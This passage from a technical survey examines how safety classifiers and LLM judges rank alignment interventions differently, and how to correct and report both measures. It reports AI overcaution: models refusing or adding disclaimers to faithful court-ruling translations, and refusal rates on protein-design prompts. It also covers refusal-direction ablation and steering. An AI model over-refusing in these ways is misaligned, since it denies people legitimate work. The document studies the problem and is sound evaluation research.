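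An over-refusal rate applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of mostly innocuous prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Old tests also become too easy. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models have largely solved XSTest, so a near-zero refusal rate on it is weak evidence that an intervention has not caused over-refusal.

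Wuhrmann and colleagues based a harder test on the work of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to translate and summarize rulings that describe violent and sexual crimes. They made 5,200 prompts from 100 passages and ran each prompt three times. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the model had refused and whether it had added a disclaimer about the content.

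| Model | Refused, summaries | Refused, translations | Disclaimer, summaries | Disclaimer, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations. A court needs a faithful translation, so these disclaimers are errors that a refusal count misses.

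The researchers then edited Llama to remove the direction in its activations associated with refusing. Its refusal rate on the test fell from 6.8% to zero, but it also became much more willing to answer harmful requests. The over-refusal rate therefore has the opposite flaw to the flagged rate, since a model that never refuses gets a perfect score.

Leading commercial models do not always improve on over-refusal and safety together. According to *Section 8* of a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a similar pattern for Mythos 5.1, which rarely over-refused but handled single harmful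 requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. The trade-off is not inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects.

Over-refusal is hardest to define for requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, some involving ordinary human proteins and others involving dangerous pathogens or toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Refusing to help with an ordinary human protein is clearly over-refusal, but to judge a refusal about a toxin, researchers would first have to agree on what a legitimate scientist should be able to ask.

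## Interventions that the two measures rank differently

Researchers who test several interventions with both a safety score and an LLM judge sometimes get two different rankings. The intervention that wins most often can have a worse safety score than one that rarely wins. Three things can cause this:

- The two measures answer different questions, such as which answer is better and whether an answer is harmful.
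- At least one of them makes mistakes about the answers it scores, which is measurement error.
- The researchers average the verdicts in different ways, for example over different prompts or against different opponents.

Measurement error means that at least one of the rankings may be wrong. With the other two causes, both rankings can be right.

### Fine-tuned models that won more and scored lower on safety

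*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found a clear reversal, though with models and judges that are now old. It compared versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on different public datasets. Some versions also had a second stage of training with DPO.

The judge's score came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, judging each pair in both orders. The score is the model's win rate in these comparisons. The safety score came from SOS-Bench, which Feuer and colleagues assembled from 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety. It is the model's average accuracy on the safety benchmarks, not the rate at which a single classifier flags its answers, and higher is better.

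| Fine-tuning | Judge's score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie data, then DPO | 40.8 | 48.9 |
| Magpie data | 18.0 | 43.9 |
| UltraChat data, then DPO | 13.8 | 48.5 |
| Tulu data, then DPO | 12.4 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat data | 9.2 | 47.9 |
| Tulu data | 4.3 | 50.6 |

The Magpie model with DPO has by far the highest judge score and the plain Tulu model has the lowest, yet the Tulu model scores 1.7 points better on safety. The safety scores have a margin of error of 0.3 points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all six models, the two measures rank nine of the 15 possible pairs in opposite orders.

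All nine reversals are between models fine-tuned on different data. Adding DPO with no other change raised both scores every time. An engineer deciding whether to add DPO would therefore have reached the same decision with either score, but the choice of dataset could depend on which score the engineer used.

Even where the scores agreed on direction, they disagreed on size. DPO raised the Tulu model's judge's score by 8.1 points and its safety score by only 0.4, which is small enough to be due to chance. It raised the Magpie model's scores by 22.8 and 5.0 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, however, the two gains in the judge's score are the same:

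$$\ln\frac{0.124}{0.876} - \ln\frac{0.043}{0.957} \approx 1.15, \qquad \ln\frac{0.408}{0.592} - \ln\frac{0.180}{0.820} \approx 1.14$$

Equal gains in strength came with very different gains in safety. DPO raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.8 points for all three datasets.

### Why style counted for so much

Feuer and colleagues ran two tests to explain the mismatch. In one, they had four LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. They calculated how closely the score on each criterion tracked the overall score across models.

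| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The 0.999 figure may overstate the influence of style on the overall verdict, because the judge rated the two together and a good general impression may have raised both. Most models had nearly identical safety ratings, probably because few Arena-Hard questions invite a harmful answer. Ratings that vary so little cannot explain much of the variation in the overall verdict, which may be why the figure for safety is lower.

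The other test is more convincing because it changed one feature at a time. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the top-scoring model, Magpie with DPO, altered all of them in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They used a language model to make most of the changes and instructed it to keep the facts. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves.

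| Change to every answer | Share of the judge's score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would therefore fall to about 35 if every answer contained an important error, and to below 2 if every answer were sarcastic. The judge may have missed many of the errors, or it may have detected them and given them little weight. Missing errors is measurement error in the ordinary sense, whereas giving them little weight is closer to measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

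None of the changes made an answer more harmful, so the test does not directly show how the judge weighs harm against style.

Most of the reversal is probably due to the two measures assessing different things. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge set-up in Arena-Hard's second version, the judge's original instructions cover helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information, but not safety. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated fairly well with human votes on Chatbot Arena (0.81), but less well with two benchmarks that have known right answers (0.40 and 0.51). A judge that closely matches human votes can still be a poor guide to safety if the voters were not considering safety.

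Feuer and colleagues warn against applying their findings to every LLM-judge benchmark, since they studied only one. That benchmark has also changed. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for rerunning such tests, lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges for the benchmark's second version. This version also corrects scores for length and formatting, which should reduce the penalty for short answers, but it does not adjust for tone.

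### Fine-tuning methods with equal win rates and unequal toxicity

Results in *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) show that the two measures can also agree about most fine-tuning methods. The paper tests ten methods on five models with 1.4 billion to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answer with the answer that people had preferred in the original dataset, and its prompt covered helpfulness, safety and conciseness.

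For safety, they used the classifier toxic-bert, which scores text in six categories such as insults and threats. They counted a violation whenever the model's answer scored more than 0.001 higher in a category than the preferred answer. Trained classifiers are rarely used for pairwise comparisons like this. The violation rates below cover only the most unsafe tenth of the prompts. SFT is plain fine-tuning on example answers, and UPO is the method Badrinath and colleagues propose.

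| Method | Win rate, five models | Violations, five models | Win rate, Llama 7B | Violations, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Offline PPO | 31.7% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 31.7% |
| SFT | 29.4% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 39.1% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| A-LOL | 10.9% | 67.7% | 15.8% | 74.6% |

The two rankings are similar when results are averaged over the five models. The six methods with the highest win rates, three of which are in the table, also have the fewest violations. UPO is first on both measures and A-LOL is last. UPO's low violation rate is weaker evidence because Badrinath and colleagues also used toxic-bert's scores to train it.

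The two measures may also agree partly because some models were badly damaged. On the three smallest models, DPO, KTO and A-LOL often produced answers five to ten times as long as those from SFT. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the low win rates to this rambling, and a model also has more chances to write something toxic in a longer answer.

On Llama 7B, DPO and SFT have almost the same win rate, 39.1% and 38.4%, but DPO has 45.8% violations and SFT has 28.5%. The choice of prompts explains this gap better than the question put to the judge, since the judge's instructions mentioned safety. The judge's comparisons came from the whole test set, most of which was harmless, while the violation rates came from the most unsafe tenth. If DPO's win rate on that tenth were 20 points lower than SFT's, its overall win rate would be only 2 points lower, which is less than half the margin of error.

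Like a win rate, the violation rate does not reflect the size of each difference. With a threshold of 0.001, a rise in an insult score from 0.010 to 0.012 counts as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.90.

### Steering that reduced toxicity and steering that won comparisons

In a more recent example, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues asked in *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026) whether a model needs to be steered at every token (a word or part of a word). They took a direction associated with toxic text from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The methods they compared all steer away from this direction with the same strength. They differ only in which tokens they steer and in their budget, the share of tokens they may steer.

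The toxicity measure was how far steering lowered a classifier's average score on the models' continuations of texts from RealToxicityPrompts. For the win rate, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared steered and unsteered answers to 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, with three random seeds.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. The win rates are for budgets of 20%, 50% and 80%, in that order. The paper plots the toxicity results as curves, so the last column describes their order.

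| Method | Tokens it steers | Win rate, GPT-5-mini | Win rate, Sonnet 4.6 | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLABS | Those furthest from the target, with a memory of recent tokens | 52.5 / 56.2 / 51.0 | 56.4 / 55.6 / 52.6 | Among the two largest at every budget |
| CFP | Those furthest from the target | 53.0 / 57.1 / 52.2 | 56.4 / 56.4 / 53.8 | Among the two largest at every budget |
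| SIA-PE | Those where the model is most uncertain | 58.6 / 54.0 / 47.1 | 56.7 / 54.0 / 49.2 | A third to a half of the two largest at the smallest budgets |
| SIA-ER | Those where uncertainty has just risen | 52.1 / 50.8 / 44.3 | 56.7 / 55.0 / 49.5 | A third to a half of the two largest at the smallest budgets |
| STS | A random selection | 51.0 / 50.1 / 43.5 | 53.2 / 52.3 / 48.5 | A third to a half of the two largest at the smallest budgets |
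| SRE | Those the autoencoder represents well | 51.2 / 53.4 / 49.0 | 53.5 / 54.7 / 49.6 | Below the two largest at every budget |
| Full steering | All | 43.2 | 44.9 | Reference point for the maximum |

At budgets of 50% and 80%, CFP and CLABS lead on both measures. In a separate test with shorter texts and a budget of 50%, CLABS lowered the average toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.12 for random selection. A developer choosing between those two would have made the same choice with either measure.

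The two measures rank SIA-PE and full steering differently. At a budget of 20%, SIA-PE has the highest win rate (58.6%) with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but one of the smallest reductions in toxicity. Full steering shows the opposite pattern. It is the benchmark for how much steering can achieve, but its answers lose to the unsteered model's with both judges.

Both reversals arise mainly because the two measures assess different things. Under its prompt, the judge considers only helpfulness, correctness, relevance and fluency, and must not reward or penalize safety unless it affects those qualities. Most AlpacaEval instructions are also harmless. This win rate therefore measures the side effects of steering rather than toxicity. The side effects of full steering are clear in the AlpacaEval answers, where perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2 and the share of repeated three-word sequences rose from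 0.01 to 0.09.

Eshraghi and colleagues attribute SIA-PE's high win rate to its light intervention. That would explain why steering did not damage the answers, but a method that changed nothing would score 50%, not 58.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard error with 600 comparisons is about 2 points and SIA-PE also reached 57.2% on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Steering may have made the text slightly more polite, and GPT-5-mini may have rewarded this despite its instructions. Sonnet gave SIA-PE no such lead, which suggests that part of the effect is specific to GPT-5-mini. The study did not test either explanation.

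The two measures also rank amounts of steering differently. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that steering a larger share of the tokens at a fixed strength has a larger effect on behaviour, so steering more tokens gives a better classifier score. But the win rates of most methods fall as that share rises, and with GPT-5-mini the win rates of CFP and CLABS are highest when 50% of the tokens are steered.

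That earlier paper used classifiers to measure the effect of steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of full steering's reduction in toxicity, which makes the two methods look almost equal. In the November study, random steering of half the tokens on the same model had win rates of 50.6% and 52.6% with the two judges, compared with 43.1% and 45.6% for full steering, a gap of about seven points with each judge. The two set-ups may not match exactly, but the comparison shows how much damage a toxicity score alone can miss. The earlier paper also measured perplexity and repetition, which did show a loss of fluency.

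Sometimes success on one measure causes failure on the other. Eshraghi and colleagues also steered Gemma to express fear. Most answers to ordinary instructions shouldn't express fear, so a method that adds it more effectively can lose more comparisons. CFP's win rate with GPT-5-mini fell from 51.6% at a budget of 20% to 42.4% at 80%, and full steering had a win rate of 38.4%. Adding fear is not a safety intervention, but a model trained to be very cautious could lose comparisons for the same reason.

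### A clear preference where few answers were unsafe

Once a model refuses nearly every harmful request, a classifier can measure little further improvement, but a judge can still prefer one refusal to another. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports several such cases. Its method monitors neurons that are more active in aggressive text. When their activity passes a threshold, the method dampens them and steers the model towards harmless text. If that fails for several tokens in a row, it replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

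Basu and colleagues tested SEDATE on harmful questions in seven languages with seven models, some of them base models and others trained to follow instructions. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers before and after the intervention. Gemini 3.6 Flash compared SEDATE's answers with those of the unmodified model under safe prompting, which adds to each question a reminder to be responsible. The table uses the paper's figures, averages the Llama Guard results over the seven languages and counts ties as half a win.

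| Model | Fall in flagged rate (points) | SEDATE wins | Ties | SEDATE loses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 48.3 | 81.1% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama base | 37.0 | 68.7% | 13.4% | 17.9% | 75.4% |
| Mistral instruct | 29.7 | 78.3% | 17.2% | 4.5% | 86.9% |
| Qwen base | 24.1 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 29.6% | 63.8% |
| Aya instruct | 5.6 | 40.7% | 50.7% | 8.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen instruct | 3.8 | 73.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% | 81.6% |
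| Llama instruct | 3.7 | 52.9% | 31.6% | 15.5% | 68.7% |

On the Aya model, the flagged rate fell by less than 6 points. Basu and colleagues say refusals were already saturated there. The judge scored half of the comparisons as ties and chose SEDATE in 83% of the rest.

The judge's instructions may explain this. They put safety first, then favor the more relevant, coherent and concise answer if both are equally safe. When both answers refuse, the judge is left to compare writing quality, and SEDATE's fixed refusal is only two short sentences long. Its win rate can then rise with no change in harm. Basu and colleagues also credit SEDATE with avoiding unnecessary refusals, but this test provides little support for that. The judge's prompt describes every question as harmful, so the judge has no reason to treat a refusal as unnecessary.

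The win rates may also contain measurement error. The prompt has the judge answer "A" if the baseline's answer is better and "B" if SEDATE's is better. This identifies which answer comes from the new method, and the letters stay the same for every pair. A bias toward the named method or the letter B would raise SEDATE's win rate on every model.

A small human study provides a partial check on the win rates. People compared 70 pairs of unlabeled answers from the Llama base model, shown in random order, and rated SEDATE at least as safe in 76% of them. Gemini had judged SEDATE better or equal in 82% of its comparisons on that model, which is compatible with the human figure given so few pairs. But the improvement on Llama base was already clear, because its flagged rate had also fallen by 37 points. The study did not include the instruct models, where the win rate is the main evidence of a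 benefit.

The two Qwen models show a different kind of reversal. SEDATE lowered the flagged rate more on the base model (24.1 points) than on the instruct model (3.8 points), but its win rate was higher on the instruct model (81.6%) than on the base model (63.8%).

The fall in the flagged rate is relative to the unmodified model, but the win rate is relative to safe prompting, which was much more effective on one Qwen model than on the other. Basu and colleagues also measured harm with a cost model, dividing each answer's cost by its length. Averaged over the seven languages, safe prompting lowered this cost by 0.053 on the Qwen base model, more than twice its effect on any other model, and by only 0.003 on Qwen instruct. SEDATE was therefore compared with a stronger baseline on the base model, so even accurate win rates are weak evidence of which model it improved more.

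### Where a judge and a classifier agree

In most of these cases, the judge and the classifier differed in more than one respect. They agree much better when both assess one answer at a time on a similar question. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in *Genesis Steering* (October 2026). They steered two models with 8 billion parameters towards complying with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones.

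Gemma 2 27B, used as a pointwise judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, compliance, off-topic text or gibberish. Bodin and colleagues compared its compliance labels with the verdicts of HarmBench's classifier on 45,200 answers to harmful requests. The labels and verdicts matched on 94.9% of answers. The judge marked 10.0% as compliance, and the classifier marked 11.5% as harmful.

Since both left most answers unmarked, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74. The published percentages also show where they disagreed:

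| | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: compliance | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Judge: anything else | 3.3% | 86.7% |

This is good evidence that replacing a trained classifier with a prompted LLM does not by itself cause large reversals. An intervention that lowered the share of harmful answers from 30% to 5% would almost certainly look successful on both measures.

The judge and the classifier could rank two interventions in opposite orders when their true rates of harmful compliance are close, such as 9% and 10%. The two agreed on only 62% of the answers that at least one of them marked, and their disagreements add up to 5.1% of all answers. These disagreements could easily reverse the ranking if they are more common for one intervention than for the other.

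Agreement was lower for refusals of harmless requests, where Bodin and colleagues compared the judge with a search for explicit phrases such as "I cannot help". The two agreed on 85.2% of 28,400 answers, with a kappa of 0.70, but the judge counted 46.3% as refusals and the search 34.4%. The judge's prompt also defined deflecting and moralizing as refusal, which the search could not detect. Two papers using these different methods could report over-refusal rates about 12 points apart for the same answers.

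### Sorting the reversals by cause

The causes are hard to separate in practice because an overall win rate depends on both the question and the mix of prompts. The earlier formula for the win rate of a judge that always prefers the safe answer can show how the mix affects a comparison of two interventions, A and B.

Suppose both face the same baseline, and for each of them exactly one of the two answers is harmful on a share $f$ of prompts. Let $w$ again be the win rate on the other prompts and $g$ the share of the safety-related comparisons that the intervention wins. If B is safer but A writes better, A has the higher overall win rate whenever

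$$f < \frac{w_A - w_B}{(w_A - w_B) + (g_B - g_A)}$$

If A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's on ordinary prompts but 50 points lower on safety-related ones, the judge will rank A, the less safe intervention, first unless more than $0.1/0.6$, or about 17%, of the comparisons are safety-related. Few general test sets contain that many dangerous requests.

The table gives the most likely cause of each reversal, along with the main reason for thinking so.

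| Reversal | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie with DPO beats Tulu with the judge but is less safe (Feuer and colleagues) | Different questions | The standard instructions do not list safety, and the prompts also differ; a bias towards style probably adds some error |
| DPO matches SFT on wins but has more violations (Badrinath and colleagues) | Different averaging | The judge saw all kinds of prompts, and the violation rate covers the most unsafe tenth |
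| SIA-PE has the top win rate but reduces toxicity little (Eshraghi and colleagues) | Different questions | The judge had to ignore safety; its unexplained preference for SIA-PE may be an error |
| Full steering sets the standard for reducing toxicity but loses to no steering (Eshraghi and colleagues) | Different questions | Steering damaged the writing, which the toxicity score does not measure |
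| The flagged rate on Aya hardly changes but SEDATE wins clearly (Basu and colleagues) | Different questions, possibly with error | The judge compared the writing of equally safe answers and knew which were SEDATE's |
| SEDATE helps Qwen base more but wins more on Qwen instruct (Basu and colleagues) | Different averaging | The flagged rate and the win rate used different opponents |

Clinicians often preferred models with high rates of harmful failures, but this was mainly an effect of averaging, since they usually chose the safer answer when the two differed in safety. A confident tone reversed some pairwise verdicts on formatting, and those reversals were measurement error. GPT-4o's leniency towards ethical refusals could be an error or could reflect a different standard for a good answer.

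Measurement error is not the main cause of any reversal in the table, perhaps because it is the hardest cause to detect. Readers can see a difference in questions or opponents from a paper's description of its methods, but detecting measurement error requires reliable labels. Eshraghi and colleagues had no human ratings, and Basu and colleagues had them for only 70 pairs.

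## How to report the two measures together

Many of the reversals in published results arise when researchers use one number to support a claim about something it does not measure. They can avoid this by deciding what they want to claim before choosing a classifier, a judge or a set of prompts. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, opens its reporting standard with the same advice.

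### State the claim first

Papers on alignment interventions usually make one of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Prompts | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm | Requests likely to draw out harmful answers | The whole interval for the change in the harm rate is below zero |
| Equal usefulness | Ordinary requests | The whole interval for the win rate is above a margin chosen in advance, such as 45% |
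| Better overall | The mix of requests expected in use | The whole interval for the win rate is above 50%, with a judge told how to weigh harm |

Equal usefulness is the easiest of these claims to make wrongly. If the changed model has a win rate of 50% on 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%, so the model could still be much worse than the original. Researchers therefore have to say how large a drop in usefulness they would accept, and then rule out a larger one.

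Researchers also need fresh prompts for the final test. If they try 20 steering strengths and report the best one, part of its advantage is luck. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends measuring the chosen setting again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

### Label answers from both models

A classifier's error rates can change when the model changes, so checking the classifier against human labels on only the baseline's answers is not enough. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared HarmBench's classifier with a small judge model for StrongREJECT on 5.3 million answers. The gap between the attack success rates measured by the two scorers varied by up to 24% across models. It varied considerably even among four models descended from Mistral 7B, two of which had undergone safety interventions.

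Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new defence. That is enough to reveal a classifier that often raises false alarms. But if only 2% of answers are harmful, the sample will contain about two harmful answers, far too few to estimate how often the classifier misses them.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measures how often 24 models refuse requests to gain power or take it from others. It follows good practice by giving the judge's dated version, deepseek-v4-flash-0731, and checking the judge against human labels. People labelled 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge matched the majority label on 88% of them. This supports the judge's general accuracy, but 60 answers are too few to show whether it is stricter with some of the 24 models than with others.

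To evaluate an intervention, the best sample is a random set of prompts with both models' answers to each. The labellers should see the answers in shuffled order without knowing which model wrote them. When harm is rare, researchers can label every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. If they label one in six of the unflagged answers, each harmful answer they find in that share counts as six.

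Human labels contain errors too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that annotators can defer to apparent authority and overlook misinformation. A statistical correction brings the classifier's result closer to the labellers' judgments, including their mistakes, so a paper should report how often the labellers agreed with one another.

### Correct the automatic numbers

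The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct a flagged rate, but its intervals become very wide when the scorer is weak. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach. Their method, known as PPI, uses the human labels only to measure the scorer's average error, and then subtracts that error from the automatic result:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

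Here $f$ is the classifier's label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $Y$ is the human label. The first average covers the $N$ answers that only the classifier has labelled, and the second covers the $n$ answers that people have labelled too. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where each $\hat\sigma^2$ is a variance.

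Suppose a classifier flags 140 of 2,000 answers, or 7%. People label another 200 answers from the same model and find 8 harmful. The classifier flags 12 of these 200, including 7 of the 8 harmful answers and 5 harmless ones. This is an overcount of 4 in 200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected harm rate is 7% − 2% = 5%.

The correction is right on average even if the classifier is poor, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

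A poor classifier can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the classifier a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. Researchers choose the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.5 in this example.

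| Method | Harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 7.0% | 5.9% to 8.1% |
| Human labels alone | 4.0% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| PPI | 5.0% | 2.4% to 7.6% |
| PPI++ | 4.5% | 2.5% to 6.5% |

The classifier's interval is the narrowest, but it estimates the flagged rate, not the harm rate. PPI++ with 200 human labels is about as precise as using 360 human labels alone.

The same formulas correct a win rate if $f$ is the judge's verdict and $Y$ is a person's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, evaluated 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models. The researchers used a random tenth of the human votes for the correction and computed 90% intervals, repeating this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations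 of judge and model pair, the interval from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, the intended rate, and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

This is good evidence for correcting a judge's win rate, but weaker evidence for using the judge at all. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' hundreds of extra verdicts seem to have added no precision.

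### What a correction cannot do

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. PPI++ has to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels, and errors in that estimate add noise. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the human labels alone only if the correlation between automatic and human scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. With 45 labels the threshold is about 0.15, and the correlation was roughly 0.14 in half of Chen and colleagues' combinations. With 200 labels the threshold falls to 0.07, which most usable classifiers should pass.

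Mani and colleagues also found that the usual PPI++ interval can be too narrow. In one test with 20 labels, it contained the true value only 87% of the time. They recommend splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results.

More automatic scoring cannot make up for a shortage of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that even with unlimited automatic scores, the best unbiased correction multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

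$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between automatic and human scores. They also proved that this factor is at most 2 when the scorer's agreement with the true labels is no higher than the evaluated model's own success rate. For safety, the success rate is the share of harmless answers. If an intervention has cut harm to 2%, a classifier must therefore be right about more than 98% of answers before it can save more than half of the labelling. A classifier that calls everything safe would be right exactly 98% of the time, and it would save nothing.

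Scores need correction even when the scorer's agreement with the true labels is high. Dorner and colleagues show that if a scorer agrees with the true labels on 96% of answers, a model's score can still be off by up to 4 points in either direction. Uncorrected scores are therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if the models differ by more than 8 points.

Even separate labels for each model may not be enough to correct the errors of a very poor judge. In the biology test where raw marks and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction both put the wrong model ahead, Fiedler also tried PPI++ with separate labels. This put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of the intervals excluded the true value. When a judge is this weak, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator.

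### How many prompts a claim needs

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety tests particularly need them because the common test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues.

A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts may still have a true harm rate of about 1%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

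$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

If no answer is harmful, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate upper limit on the harm rate. Ruling out a harm rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer. These figures assume that people have checked every answer. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags none of 300 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

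Win rates need large samples too. If a changed model wins 55% of 300 comparisons with no ties, the 95% interval is

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{300}} = 0.55 \pm 0.056$$

or about 49% to 61%. It includes 50%, so the result does not show an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, researchers would need about 780 prompts.

Ties narrow the interval because each counts as half a win, a score between a win and a loss. With 120 wins, 90 ties and 90 losses, the win rate is again 55%, but the interval runs from 50.3% to 59.7% and just excludes 50%. Readers can check the interval only if the paper reports all three counts.

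Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so sampling five answers to each of 300 prompts does not give 1,500 independent results. The calculation should treat each prompt as one unit.

### Why both models should answer the same prompts

If two models answer different prompts, one of them may get an easier set. Random assignment makes this a matter of chance, but it still adds noise that researchers can avoid. Suppose people label a baseline model's and a changed model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts:

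| | Changed model harmful | Changed model harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline harmful | 30 | 20 |
| Baseline harmless | 5 | 945 |

The harm rate falls from 5.0% to 3.5%. Had these rates come from two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the interval for the fall would be 1.5 ± 1.8 points, which includes no change. With the same prompts, the 975 on which the models agree drop out, and only the 20 improvements and 5 new failures matter:

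$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{(20+5) - \frac{(20-5)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The interval is then 1.5 ± 1.0 points, so harm has fallen. Using the same prompts also lets the researchers read the five new failures, which may have something in common.

### A limit on harm or a weighted score

Researchers who have corrected both numbers still need a rule for choosing between models. They can set a limit on harm and pick the highest win rate among the models that meet it, or they can combine the numbers into one score, such as

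$$\text{score} = \text{win rate} - k \times \text{harm rate}$$

| Model | Harm rate | Win rate | Score with $k=3$ | Score with $k=5$ | Meets a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 62% | 53 | 47 | No |
| B | 1% | 54% | 51 | 49 | Yes |

Model A ranks first if $k$ is below 4, and model B ranks first if $k$ is above 4. If the limit is 2%, only model B qualifies.

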